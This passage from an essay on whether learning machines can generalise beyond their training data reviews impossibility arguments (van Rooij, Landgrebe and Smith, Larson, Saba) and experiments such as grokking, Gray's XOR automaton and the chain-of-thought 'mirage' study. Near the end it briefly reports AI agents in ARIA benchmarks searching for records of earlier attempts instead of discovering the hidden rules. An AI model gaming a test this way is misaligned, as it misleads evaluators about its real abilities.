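Which of the fitting rules a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias. Suppose the learner is a single artificial neuron. It gives each switch a weight, adds up the weights of the switches that are down, and answers "on" if the total reaches a threshold t. It can follow the rule "at least two", for instance with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. It cannot follow "exactly two". The lamp is off when all switches are up, so t must be above zero. Each pair of weights must reach t, and adding the three pairs counts every weight twice, so

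2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≥ 3t

The three weights therefore add up to at least 1.5t, which is more than t, so the neuron outputs "on" for the untested setting. The neuron's design, rather than the seven observations, determined this output.

A program that stores the seven observations and answers "off" to anything else has the opposite bias. If the lamp lights only when exactly two switches are on, this program is right and the neuron is wrong. Every learner goes beyond its data in some such way, and how well it does so depends on whether its bias suits the world it is in.

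Mathematicians can prove that some learners generalise, given certain assumptions. A rule's true error is the chance that it gets a fresh case from the training distribution, D₀, wrong. Assume that the learner chooses among N rules, that one of them is correct, and that the m training examples are independent draws from D₀. A bad rule, with a true error above ε, fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that at least one bad rule fits them all is less than N(1 − ε)^m. With 10^24 rules, an ε of 1% and 6,000 examples, that chance is below 1%. A lamp with a hundred switches has about 10^30 settings, so 6,000 examples cover practically none of them. Even so, there is at least a 99% chance that any rule the learner finds that fits all 6,000 will be right on at least 99% of new draws.

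This kind of reasoning goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The simple bound is useless for large neural networks because they can represent so many rules, and researchers still only partly understand why these networks generalise as well as they do.

Sceptics can also question the bound's assumptions that the learner can reach the correct rule, or something close to it, and that new cases come from D₀. If new cases come from a different distribution D₁, engineers call this distribution shift. In the extreme case, D₁ produces cases that D₀ would never or hardly ever produce. The eighth setting of the lamp is out of distribution in this sense if whoever collected the data never pushed all three switches down.

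A program that recognises cats in new photographs routinely works outside the strict range of its examples. It therefore does more than interpolate in the geometric sense, which requires a new case to lie between known ones. Almost no new case does when there are many measurements. Given 1,000 photographs, the chance that a new one falls between the darkest and the brightest at a particular pixel is 999 in 1,001. The chance that it does so on 3,000 independent measurements at once is about 0.25%. Real pixels are not independent, so the true figure will differ. The common claim that learning machines merely interpolate is closer to the truth if it only means that they predict new cases from their similarity to known ones. But this explains little until someone specifies which similarities count, and the learner's bias determines that too.

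### A proof from computational complexity

A proof of impossibility would have to show that no bias a machine could have is good enough. The most ambitious attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which presents a proof that making a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable. In computer science, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. If a method takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, a problem of size 100 takes about 10^30 steps, so a task can be possible in principle and still never be completed.

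They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and make things easy for her. She can draw as many examples as she likes of what people do in various situations, without errors or bias in the data. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. They even grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a program of the kind she wants exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

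- Given: a size limit K, and a way of drawing pairs (s, b) of a situation and a behaviour from a distribution D.
- Find: a program A no longer than K which, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. If 4 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 4% of the time, and A has to do slightly better. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia therefore needs only a modest chance of finding a program that is modestly better than guessing.

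The Ingenia theorem states that even this is intractable. The proof compares the problem to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw strings of n bits, each with a yes-or-no label, and knows that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.

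Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The solver could run it repeatedly on the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test each program it returned on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program could have beaten chance. If no program beat chance, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found one that did. The solver would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the fast method cannot exist.

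Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it seems. They argue that the theorem also rules out building the mind piece by piece, because a quick way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a quick way to make the whole.

The reduction is valid, but Guerzhoy found that it proves something else. It shows that no fast method can learn every rule that a short, efficient program could follow. Computer scientists have accepted this for decades, and cryptography depends on it, because a good cipher is easy to run but infeasible to learn from samples. The reduction works only if Dr. Ingenia's method succeeds on the puzzle's distribution, which has nothing to do with people. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on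 the puzzle, and then it would not help solve it. The appendix to the proof in fact requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution".

Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The proof doesn't describe human behaviour, so "human-like behaviour" can be replaced with "the right label for an ImageNet photograph" and every step still holds. The theorem would then imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. The 2012 network succeeded because of its bias. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, so whatever it learns about an ear in one corner applies everywhere else.

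The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard because the general class it belongs to is hard. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is hard in general, but easy if the towns lie along one straight road. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure, such as the grammar of sentences and the rules that chess players follow. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has shown that this structure makes behaviour easy to learn, but the theorem doesn't show that behaviour is hard to learn either.

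Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier by assuming ideal conditions, but they also make it harder by requiring a method that works for any distribution. Their intractability result is therefore not, as they claim, a lower bound on how hard the task is in the real world.

One way to try to repair the proof is to point out that people can carry out algorithms designed to be unlearnable. A person with a secret random key can encrypt messages by hand, and no learner without the key will predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that such cases are uninteresting, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the working on paper. The theorem also only requires a program to beat chance on average across situations, so a program could meet that standard despite a small share of unpredictable cases. In ordinary text, a language model picks an acceptable next word far more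 often than a random draw from the dictionary would. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless maintain that existing systems fail even this low standard. Since the standard concerns what happens as situations grow longer without limit, testing their claim would require a precise definition of human behaviour in ever longer situations, which they don't offer.

Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof, and the proof's authors do not seem to have replied in print. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from natural history. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt and which would make a vast range of apparently hard problems easy, or something exponentially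 unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. These are not quite the only options, because intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, whereas evolution solved a problem of one size, took billions of years, and did not learn from samples of human behaviour. The point about size also weakens the original proof, because human minds are all roughly the same size, and a result about growth without limit doesn't show how much computation that size requires.

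Even if the theorem applied to people, it would not support the second premise. Dr. Ingenia has an unlimited supply of perfect examples of human intelligence but still can't find a program that fits them.

### Processes whose past is a poor guide

Another argument is based on distribution shift. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human dialogue, that computers can do only what mathematical models describe, and that no such model of dialogue is possible. They argue that dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough of it to train a machine. They also hold that much of what speakers mean is implicit and so missing from any record, and that a trained model gives wrong outputs on data from a new distribution. Chatbots can now talk at length about whatever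 a user brings up, which makes the difficulty of collecting enough dialogue look much smaller than it did in 2019.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for some quantity X, if the average of X along one very long history equals the average of X across all possible histories. In symbols, for a process that runs from time 0 to T:

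lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫ X(t) dt = E[X]

They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to illustrate how this equality fails. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses has her wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a decline of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after a hundred rounds the expected wealth is about $13,000 but the typical player has 52 cents, with nearly all the money held by a few very lucky players.

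When a process is not ergodic, the average over a population can be a poor guide to what happens to one member of it. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. An engineer measures error on data from a distribution D₀ and hopes that it will be similar in use. If the process that generates the data is not ergodic, they argue, the machine will meet a distribution D₁ containing cases that D₀ lacked, and a low error in training gives "no guarantee as to future performance". They regard human beings and their surroundings as complex systems of this kind, and conclude that nobody can sample human intelligence adequately and that no machine will ever have it.

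The gamble is a poor example of something a machine can't learn. Wealth in it is not ergodic, but a learner that watched a few hundred rounds would discover the two multipliers and how often each comes up, and could then work out the odds for any player at any later time. A simpler process is also non-ergodic but easy to predict. If someone draws a coin from a bag holding one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever, any one history is all heads or all tails, while the average across histories is half heads. Yet the first toss is enough to predict all the others. A machine trained only on the two-headed coin would fail on the two-tailed one, but a machine trained on histories of both could learn that each toss repeats the first, and so predict either coin correctly.

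Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which lack its regularity. If they are right, the obstacle to learning is the lack of regularity, and showing that a process isn't ergodic doesn't show that it lacks regularity.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that generalisation is impossible. For small shifts there is a partial guarantee. If the change from D₀ to D₁ moves only 3% of the probability, a model that made mistakes on 5% of cases will make them on at most 8%. For large shifts there is no such guarantee, but a learner may still be right. The neuron is right about the eighth setting of the lamp if the rule is "at least two", even though that setting had no chance of appearing in its training data. This wasn't guaranteed, because the data also fit the rule "exactly two".

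Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads). Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 twenty-token sequences, and almost any question a few lines long is absent from every training set. If they mean sequences that follow a rule or a combination missing from the training data, researchers can test the prediction by experiment.

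Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly against people who cite the universal approximation theorems. These theorems, from 1989, show that a neural network with one hidden layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like. Some enthusiasts infer that a large enough network could learn to be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorems assume a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorems do rule out one possible proof of impossibility, that a network could not represent the right function. Guerzhoy accordingly finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments depend on whether a machine could learn the right function from a feasible amount of data.

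### Would the same argument rule out human learning?

If the argument from ergodicity shows that learning from past data can't prepare a machine for new conditions, it seems to show the same for people, who live in the same changing world and also learn about it from the past. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. But they also describe themselves as strict materialists, so by their own account the brain is a physical system that copes with non-ergodic surroundings. Such surroundings therefore don't rule out intelligence in a physical system.

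Their argument then has to rest on another claim, that nobody can obtain a good enough model of the brain. They think we will never know the brain's equations and starting state, which would cover some 10^26 interacting particles, though they do not think the brain would be uncomputable if we did. Their claim is plausible for an exact copy of a brain, but its relevance to learning from examples is less clear, since nobody writes down a brain's equations in that case.

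Landgrebe and Smith claim that there can be no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems well enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that the book in which they first set out their full case supports only the weaker claim that we know of none. A proof of impossibility would look like Turing's for the halting problem, which assumes that a program can always tell whether other programs will stop and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing like that. To support their claim that no future mathematics will help, they cite the opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg, and Rapaport remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

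Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be so good. Human drivers are imperfect, and people fail to understand puns. Steam engines are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, yet people build them without modelling every detail. All models leave things out, and an agent that tried to take in everything would never act. If imperfect models are enough for people, it takes a further argument to show that they are not enough for machines. Rapaport asks whether people are supposed to have some mysterious, vital power that machines lack.

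Rapaport thought in 2023 that neural networks trained on statistics would probably not reach general intelligence by themselves, and that engineers would have to combine them with explicit reasoning and common sense. But he objects that Landgrebe and Smith turned a list of research problems into a proof. Landgrebe and Smith come close to agreeing with him about benchmarks. They argue that benchmark scores overstate what models can do, but concede that this would not show general intelligence to be impossible.

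### Inference to an explanation

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Erik Larson argues that machines are limited by the type of reasoning they use. He draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided inference into three types. Deduction applies a rule. If rain makes the street wet and it is raining, then the street is wet. Induction generalises from cases. If the street has been wet after each of the last fifty showers, we infer that it will be wet after the next. Abduction goes from a surprising fact to a possible explanation. If the street is wet but the roofs are dry, perhaps a water main has burst. According to Larson, machine learning is only induction, but intelligence depends on abduction, which neither of the other types can replace and nobody knows how to program. He disputes the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, but treats its possibility as an open scientific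 question, so his claim is an epistemic "cannot" in Rapaport's terms.

Programmers have worked on abduction for decades. Rapaport cites, among others, Jerry Hobbs and colleagues, whose 1993 system interpreted a text by looking for the best-scoring set of assumptions that would explain why the text would be true. A defender of Larson can answer that such programs choose among explanations built from pieces that people wrote in by hand. Choosing among explanations is easier than coming up with them. Once someone has listed the possible causes of a wet street (rain, a burst main, a street-cleaning lorry) and said how likely each one is, probability theory can rank them.

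But even here there is no logical barrier between induction and abduction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Its hypotheses include the burst main and everything else a program can express. Its predictions converge on the truth in any world that follows a computable rule. No real machine can run this method, since the list of programs is endless and some never stop. A real learner differs from this ideal in how much computation it can spend on the search, so Larson's objection again becomes a question about how well a machine's bias leads it to promising hypotheses.

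I think the best reply to Larson is that a trained machine need not reason the way it learned. Pretraining is inductive, since it adjusts weights to fit a large number of cases. But the cases include medical diagnoses, detective stories and accident reports, in which writers reason from evidence to causes. A computation that infers the disease from the symptoms helps to predict the next word of a diagnosis, so training favours weights that perform it. Natural selection likewise produced people capable of abduction, though it is not itself abduction. Whether training has produced good abduction in any model is an empirical question. Zahavy's example of general relativity sets a standard that hardly any human meets.

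### Exact truths from finitely many cases

Walid Saba, who works on language understanding, argues that exact truths cannot be learned from finitely many cases. Addition is a good test because it holds for all numbers, while any collection of worked sums is finite. Even if a machine is trained on a billion sums, infinitely many other rules agree with addition on all of them and differ from it elsewhere.

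Hume was right that examples alone cannot make a conclusion about unseen cases certain, but a learner can still arrive at a rule that is correct for those cases. For example, a learner that considers only formulas of the form ax + by + c can learn addition from three sums. From 0 + 0 = 0 it gets c = 0, from 1 + 0 = 1 it gets a = 1, and from 0 + 1 = 1 it gets b = 1. The resulting formula, x + y, is correct for every pair of numbers.

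Saba could fairly respond that this conclusion depends mostly on the restriction to such formulas. A result E. Mark Gold published in 1967 needs a much weaker assumption. Suppose the learner has an endless list of possible rules and always adopts the first one that fits every case so far. If the true rule is on the list, only finitely many wrong ones come before it. As long as every possible case eventually appears, each of these wrong rules will at some point fail to fit a case. The learner will therefore settle on a rule that is correct everywhere after finitely many cases, and never change it. This might take an extremely long time, and the learner can never tell that it has happened.

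A neural network's use of approximate numbers doesn't matter much either. If the lamp's rule is "at least two", a neuron with a threshold of 1.5 could have weights of 0.97 or 1.04 and still give the right answer for all eight settings, because each total only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

Neither a machine nor a person can be certain from finitely many cases that a rule has no exceptions. Mathematicians establish theorems by proving them rather than by checking examples, and a machine can do that too. Although AlphaProof learned from examples, its theorems are certain because a program checked the proofs.

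## Experiments on rules and combinations missing from the training data

No proof settles how far a learner can go beyond its examples, so researchers leave something out of the training data and test the learner on it. They can leave out a case, a combination or a rule. A child who has practised hundreds of sums but never 17 + 26 is missing a case. If she can add and multiply but has never done both in one problem, she is missing a combination. If nobody has told her about square roots, she is missing a rule. Machines perform very differently on these three tests, and a result about missing cases is weak evidence about missing rules.

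### Missing cases

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small neural networks on arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. In this arithmetic 60 + 50 is 13. They trained one network on half of the division table and kept the other half for testing. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes just before 6. Within a thousand steps the network answered the training half almost perfectly, but it showed hardly any sign of generalising for the first hundred thousand. It then improved, and after close to a million steps it answered nearly all of the other half correctly too. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking.

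Later work explained much of the delay. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by adding angles, which works for every pair, including pairs missing from the training data. This method had been developing inside the network well before the test scores jumped. Training penalised large weights, and the general method needs smaller weights overall than storing each answer separately, so the stored answers eventually faded. Other researchers soon found that similar networks sometimes learn a different method for the same task.

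A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the network may only have found a good measure of similarity and then interpolated. Once the numbers lie on circles, a sum missing from the training data lies between sums the network was trained on.

### The XOR experiment

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, addresses this objection with a test in which relying on similar cases gives the wrong answer. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, has to predict a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together at each step under a fixed rule. In the main test, the row is a ring of 101 cells. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule is called XOR ("exclusive or").

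Three cells can hold eight patterns, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries:

| Pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the entry for 111 is missing. The correct value is 1, but the three patterns that differ from 111 in a single cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. A learner that goes by the nearest cases will therefore answer 0. A wider vote doesn't help. The patterns 100, 010 and 001 give 1 and the most distant one, 000, gives 0, so all seven together vote four to three for 0. Nor does it help to give nearer patterns more weight. If a pattern that differs in d cells has weight w(d), the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 come to

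3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3)

This can't be above zero if nearer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. So a similarity vote can at best tie, whichever of the eight entries is missing.

Gray never corrected the network on the missing entry. Wherever that pattern occurred, at any step, the training process ignored the network's output for that cell. But the network had to predict four steps in a row, with each prediction serving as the input for the next, and this gave the missing entry a way to affect cells that did count. Here is a stretch of seven cells with nothing but 0s on either side:

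| | If the network outputs 1 for 111 (right) | If it outputs 0 for 111 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0011100 | 0011100 |
| After one step | 0101010 | 0100010 |
| After two steps | 1101011 | 1110111 |

After one step, the middle cell comes from 111, so the network gets no correction there. That cell helps determine three cells of the next row, and a wrong value makes all three wrong. Those three come from 101, 010 and 101, which are ordinary training patterns, so their errors count. If the network has the other seven entries right, it can remove these errors only by changing its output for 111.

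Gray repeated each set-up from ten random starting points and counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70% of the missing cases right. The table includes results for a wider rule, in which a cell's next value depends on five cells, so the rule has 32 entries.

| Missing entries | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 (XOR, each entry in turn) | 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
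| 1 of 8 (XOR, the six entries with no success after 50 passes) | 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| 8 of 32 (wider rule) | 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
| 14 of 32 (wider rule) | 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
| 16 of 32 (wider rule) | 50 passes | 0 of 10 |
| 8 of 32 (wider rule) | Predicting one step only | 0 of 10 |

For 111 itself, no run succeeded after 50 passes, but four of ten did after 220. In the XOR runs, the network was wrong about the missing entry almost every time until it got about 85% of the other cells right, and then improved sharply. Before that point, its other mistakes probably hid the effect of the missing entry. Gray examined two networks that recovered the entry perfectly and found that they computed XOR.

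The network failed when it predicted only the next row. In that setup, a wrong value for a missing entry had no later consequences, and the network got 63.1% of the missing cases right, about what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer (62.5%).

The title of Gray's paper overstates the result. The network practised seven of the eight XOR entries, so it completed a rule rather than learning one it had never seen. The wider rule isn't pure XOR, and the proof that similarity must fail does not cover it. The training method was unusual, since the network passed on its predictions as probabilities. When Gray made it round them to 0 or 1 first, only one run in ten succeeded on the wider rule. Language models pretrain on real text rather than on their own predictions. Still, a single clear success is enough to refute the claim that networks of this type can only interpolate.

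### No example and no evidence

Gray's network had no example of the missing entry, but it had a lot of evidence about it. The second premise conflates having no examples of something with having nothing to learn it from. Urbain Le Verrier had no observation of Neptune to work from, but he used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet had to be, which led astronomers to find Neptune in 1846.

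A defender could reply that the irregularities, like the later cells in the XOR experiment, were examples in a broader sense. The second premise then means that a learner can't acquire something if nothing in its data bears on it. That is hard to dispute, but the argument now needs a much stronger third premise, namely that nothing people have written or measured bears on how an artificial intelligence would work or what it would do. The fact that nobody has built one yet doesn't establish that.

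Gray calculated that two steps of the XOR automaton always contain enough information to determine the missing values, with about 31 equations for 12 or 13 unknown cells. Yet 72 of the first 80 runs failed, so having enough information did not guarantee success.

### Missing combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, and neural networks used to be very bad at it. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In the training data, "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs also appeared in many kinds of phrases. When tested on phrases containing "jump", the networks got at most about 1% right. Five years later, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a stream of small tasks in which words kept changing their meaning, so that it constantly had to recombine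 them. It made almost no mistakes on tests of this kind, but still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training data.

Gray's second experiment used seven operations on the whole numbers from 0 to 63, with two operations in each problem. It also left a combination out of training, one of the 49 possible ordered pairs of operations. The network received five numbers and had to work out from the first four which two operations connected them. It then had to write out a short calculation that used both operations, the second on the fifth number. Here the network was trained in the ordinary way for language models.

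Gray did this with each of the 49 pairs in turn. On average, the network solved 41.8% of the problems with the missing pair, while the best similarity-based method solved 4.3%. The network solved between 88% and 94% of problems with pairs it had practised. Accuracy on the missing pairs ranged from 9% to 73%, and the hardest pairs involved operations that resemble each other. On the four pairs Gray studied most closely, average accuracy fell from about 53% to 21% when the network had to name the operations without writing any intermediate results.

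For comparison, Gray wrote a program that first learned what each operation does from the same training data and then tried every pair. On the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists results, it was right at least 99% of the time. The training data therefore contained nearly all the evidence needed, and the transformer used less than half of it.

### The "mirage" study

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that this apparent reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

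The tasks use strings of letters and two operations. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem requires applying two operations in a row and writing out the intermediate string. The models got 100% of new strings right when the combination of operations had appeared in training. When they were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, they wrote a completely correct solution 0.01% of the time. When the problem included an operation absent from training, they scored 0%.

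Models trained on three combinations wrote the correct intermediate steps for the fourth but gave the wrong answer. Other models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order. All their answers were right, but all their intermediate steps were wrong. The order makes no difference to the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so a model could follow the order it was trained on and still get the correct string. This is good evidence that written steps don't always show how a model got its answer.

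The 0% result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. A model that has only practised replacing letters has no evidence of what the symbol for the other operation means. Any learner in that position, including a person, could only guess.

The 0.01% is a real failure, since anyone who has moved one letter to the end as part of other problems can do it twice. But the models had seen only three combinations of two operations, so their training did little to make them treat the operations as separate parts. Gray's network was trained on 48 combinations of seven operations and did far better with the missing one. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the variety of combinations may not fully explain the difference in results, but Lake and Baroni's later result suggests that it matters. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned the missing combination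 when it made up only about 0.015% of a further round of training data. A sceptic can call this a patch, since the models did need examples. But so few examples can hardly have taught the operations from scratch, so the models must already have had most of what they needed.

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem, a version of the partial guarantee for small distribution shifts. Let Δ be how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and let B be the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, for n training examples,

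test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This limit is uninformative for large shifts. When Δ is 1, it is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so the evidence for their interpretation has to come from the experiments.

Some of the models were tiny, but Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they trained others with up to three billion weights and fine-tuned two existing language models with 8 and 14 billion. They acknowledge that strings of letters lack the richness of ordinary language, and that nobody outside the companies that make commercial models knows exactly what those models were trained on. Gray's results are compatible with their main finding, because Gray agrees that transformers often fall back on matching patterns. The results contradict only the stronger claim that transformers can do nothing else.

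### Longer inputs

Transformers have particular trouble with inputs longer than those they trained on. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on strings of four letters, the models failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained various networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 500. One task was to determine whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, which is XOR extended to more than two inputs. The transformers did little better than chance, while recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a running record, were perfect.

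Both types of network had the same examples, so the difference came from their design. Transformers tend to fail here partly because of how they represent position. What a network learns about the digit in position 12 may not help it with a digit in position 45. In 2024, Hanseul Cho and colleagues reduced this problem for addition by giving the same position label to all the digits that belong in the same column. A small transformer trained on sums of up to 30 digits could then add numbers of up to 200 digits. The network still learned only from the shorter sums, but the researchers had built a useful fact about addition into the labels.

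A network that is given the rule can also fail when the calculation is long. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), a transformer given the rule predicted either of the next two rows almost perfectly, but did worse when it had to skip two or three rows and predict the one after them directly. A person would also find this hard without writing down the rows in between.

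### Language models that stop at a past date

Removing every trace of a rule from the internet is hard, but text from before anybody thought of the rule can't contain it. Several groups have therefore trained language models only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that merely telling an ordinary model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

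One of the largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from English text published before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether such models could write Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, and the models had a hundred attempts at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, although their results improved somewhat with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

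In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model with so many attempts could also have made such a small change by luck. The examples in the prompt were talkie's only source for Python, and the code it wrote stayed close to them.

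Researchers can also measure a model's surprisal, or how improbable it rates a text, on descriptions of later events. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. The average rose after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise, starting around the cut-off dates of the models it tested. One would expect this if the world gradually moved away from the distribution that the old text came from.

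A model may give no sign that a question is beyond its knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Its explanations were grammatically flawless but completely wrong. A scholar of that time could not have explained Bitcoin either, but a sensible one would have admitted not knowing what it was.

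Scientific discoveries make a fairer test, since texts written before a discovery may contain evidence for it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training data would not include the theory, but it would include special relativity and the observation, by then half a century old, that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

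Attempts of this kind have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described phenomena to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. But it usually produced plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting them to the phenomena.

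Zahavy's argument about abduction would predict these failures, but the models are also weak by current standards. talkie does worse than a modern model of the same design even on questions someone in 1930 could have answered, partly because scanning errors garble much of the old text. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans was only 30% as effective as training on versions transcribed by people. A failure by such a model doesn't show whether a much stronger one would succeed.

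A success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has picked up some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent as a possible test, but if talkie described a helicopter, its training data might have included a description of one.

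Tests set in invented worlds avoid the problem of dates. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built benchmarks in which AI agents must discover the hidden rules of a simulated world. Information leaked there as well, when some agents in early runs looked for the records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

### What success depended on

In these experiments, evidence about the missing rule or combination was necessary but often not enough. The amount and variety of that evidence mattered a great deal. When 8 of the 32 entries for Gray's wider rule were missing, 24 were still visible, and the network recovered the rule sooner and more reliably than it recovered XOR, which had only seven visible entries. When half of the 32 entries were missing, the network failed every time.

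The evidence also had to rule out rough approximations. One of Gray's operations discards the last binary digit of a number, so different inputs can give the same output. The network could fit the practised pairs fairly well without representing this operation exactly, and it solved only 28% of the problems when the missing pair was this operation followed by XOR. 张 also describes a study where something similar may have happened, in which a model trained on simulated planets produced a different law of gravity for each system.

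The learner's design determined whether it could use what the data contained, as the position labels for addition show. Writing out intermediate steps also helped, at least when the network had practised doing so. Networks with the same design and data succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others, so a failed run is weak evidence that a network of that type can't learn the task.

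None of these conditions requires an example of the missing thing itself, so the second premise is false for single entries and for combinations of familiar parts. Models have so far mostly failed to infer whole rules, in some cases because the data contained no relevant evidence and in others perhaps because the models were too weak to use it. In every clear success, the researchers knew the right answer in advance and could check that the evidence pointed to it. Nobody yet knows how much evidence human writing contains about abilities that no human has shown.

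## Whether an imitator can outperform those it imitates

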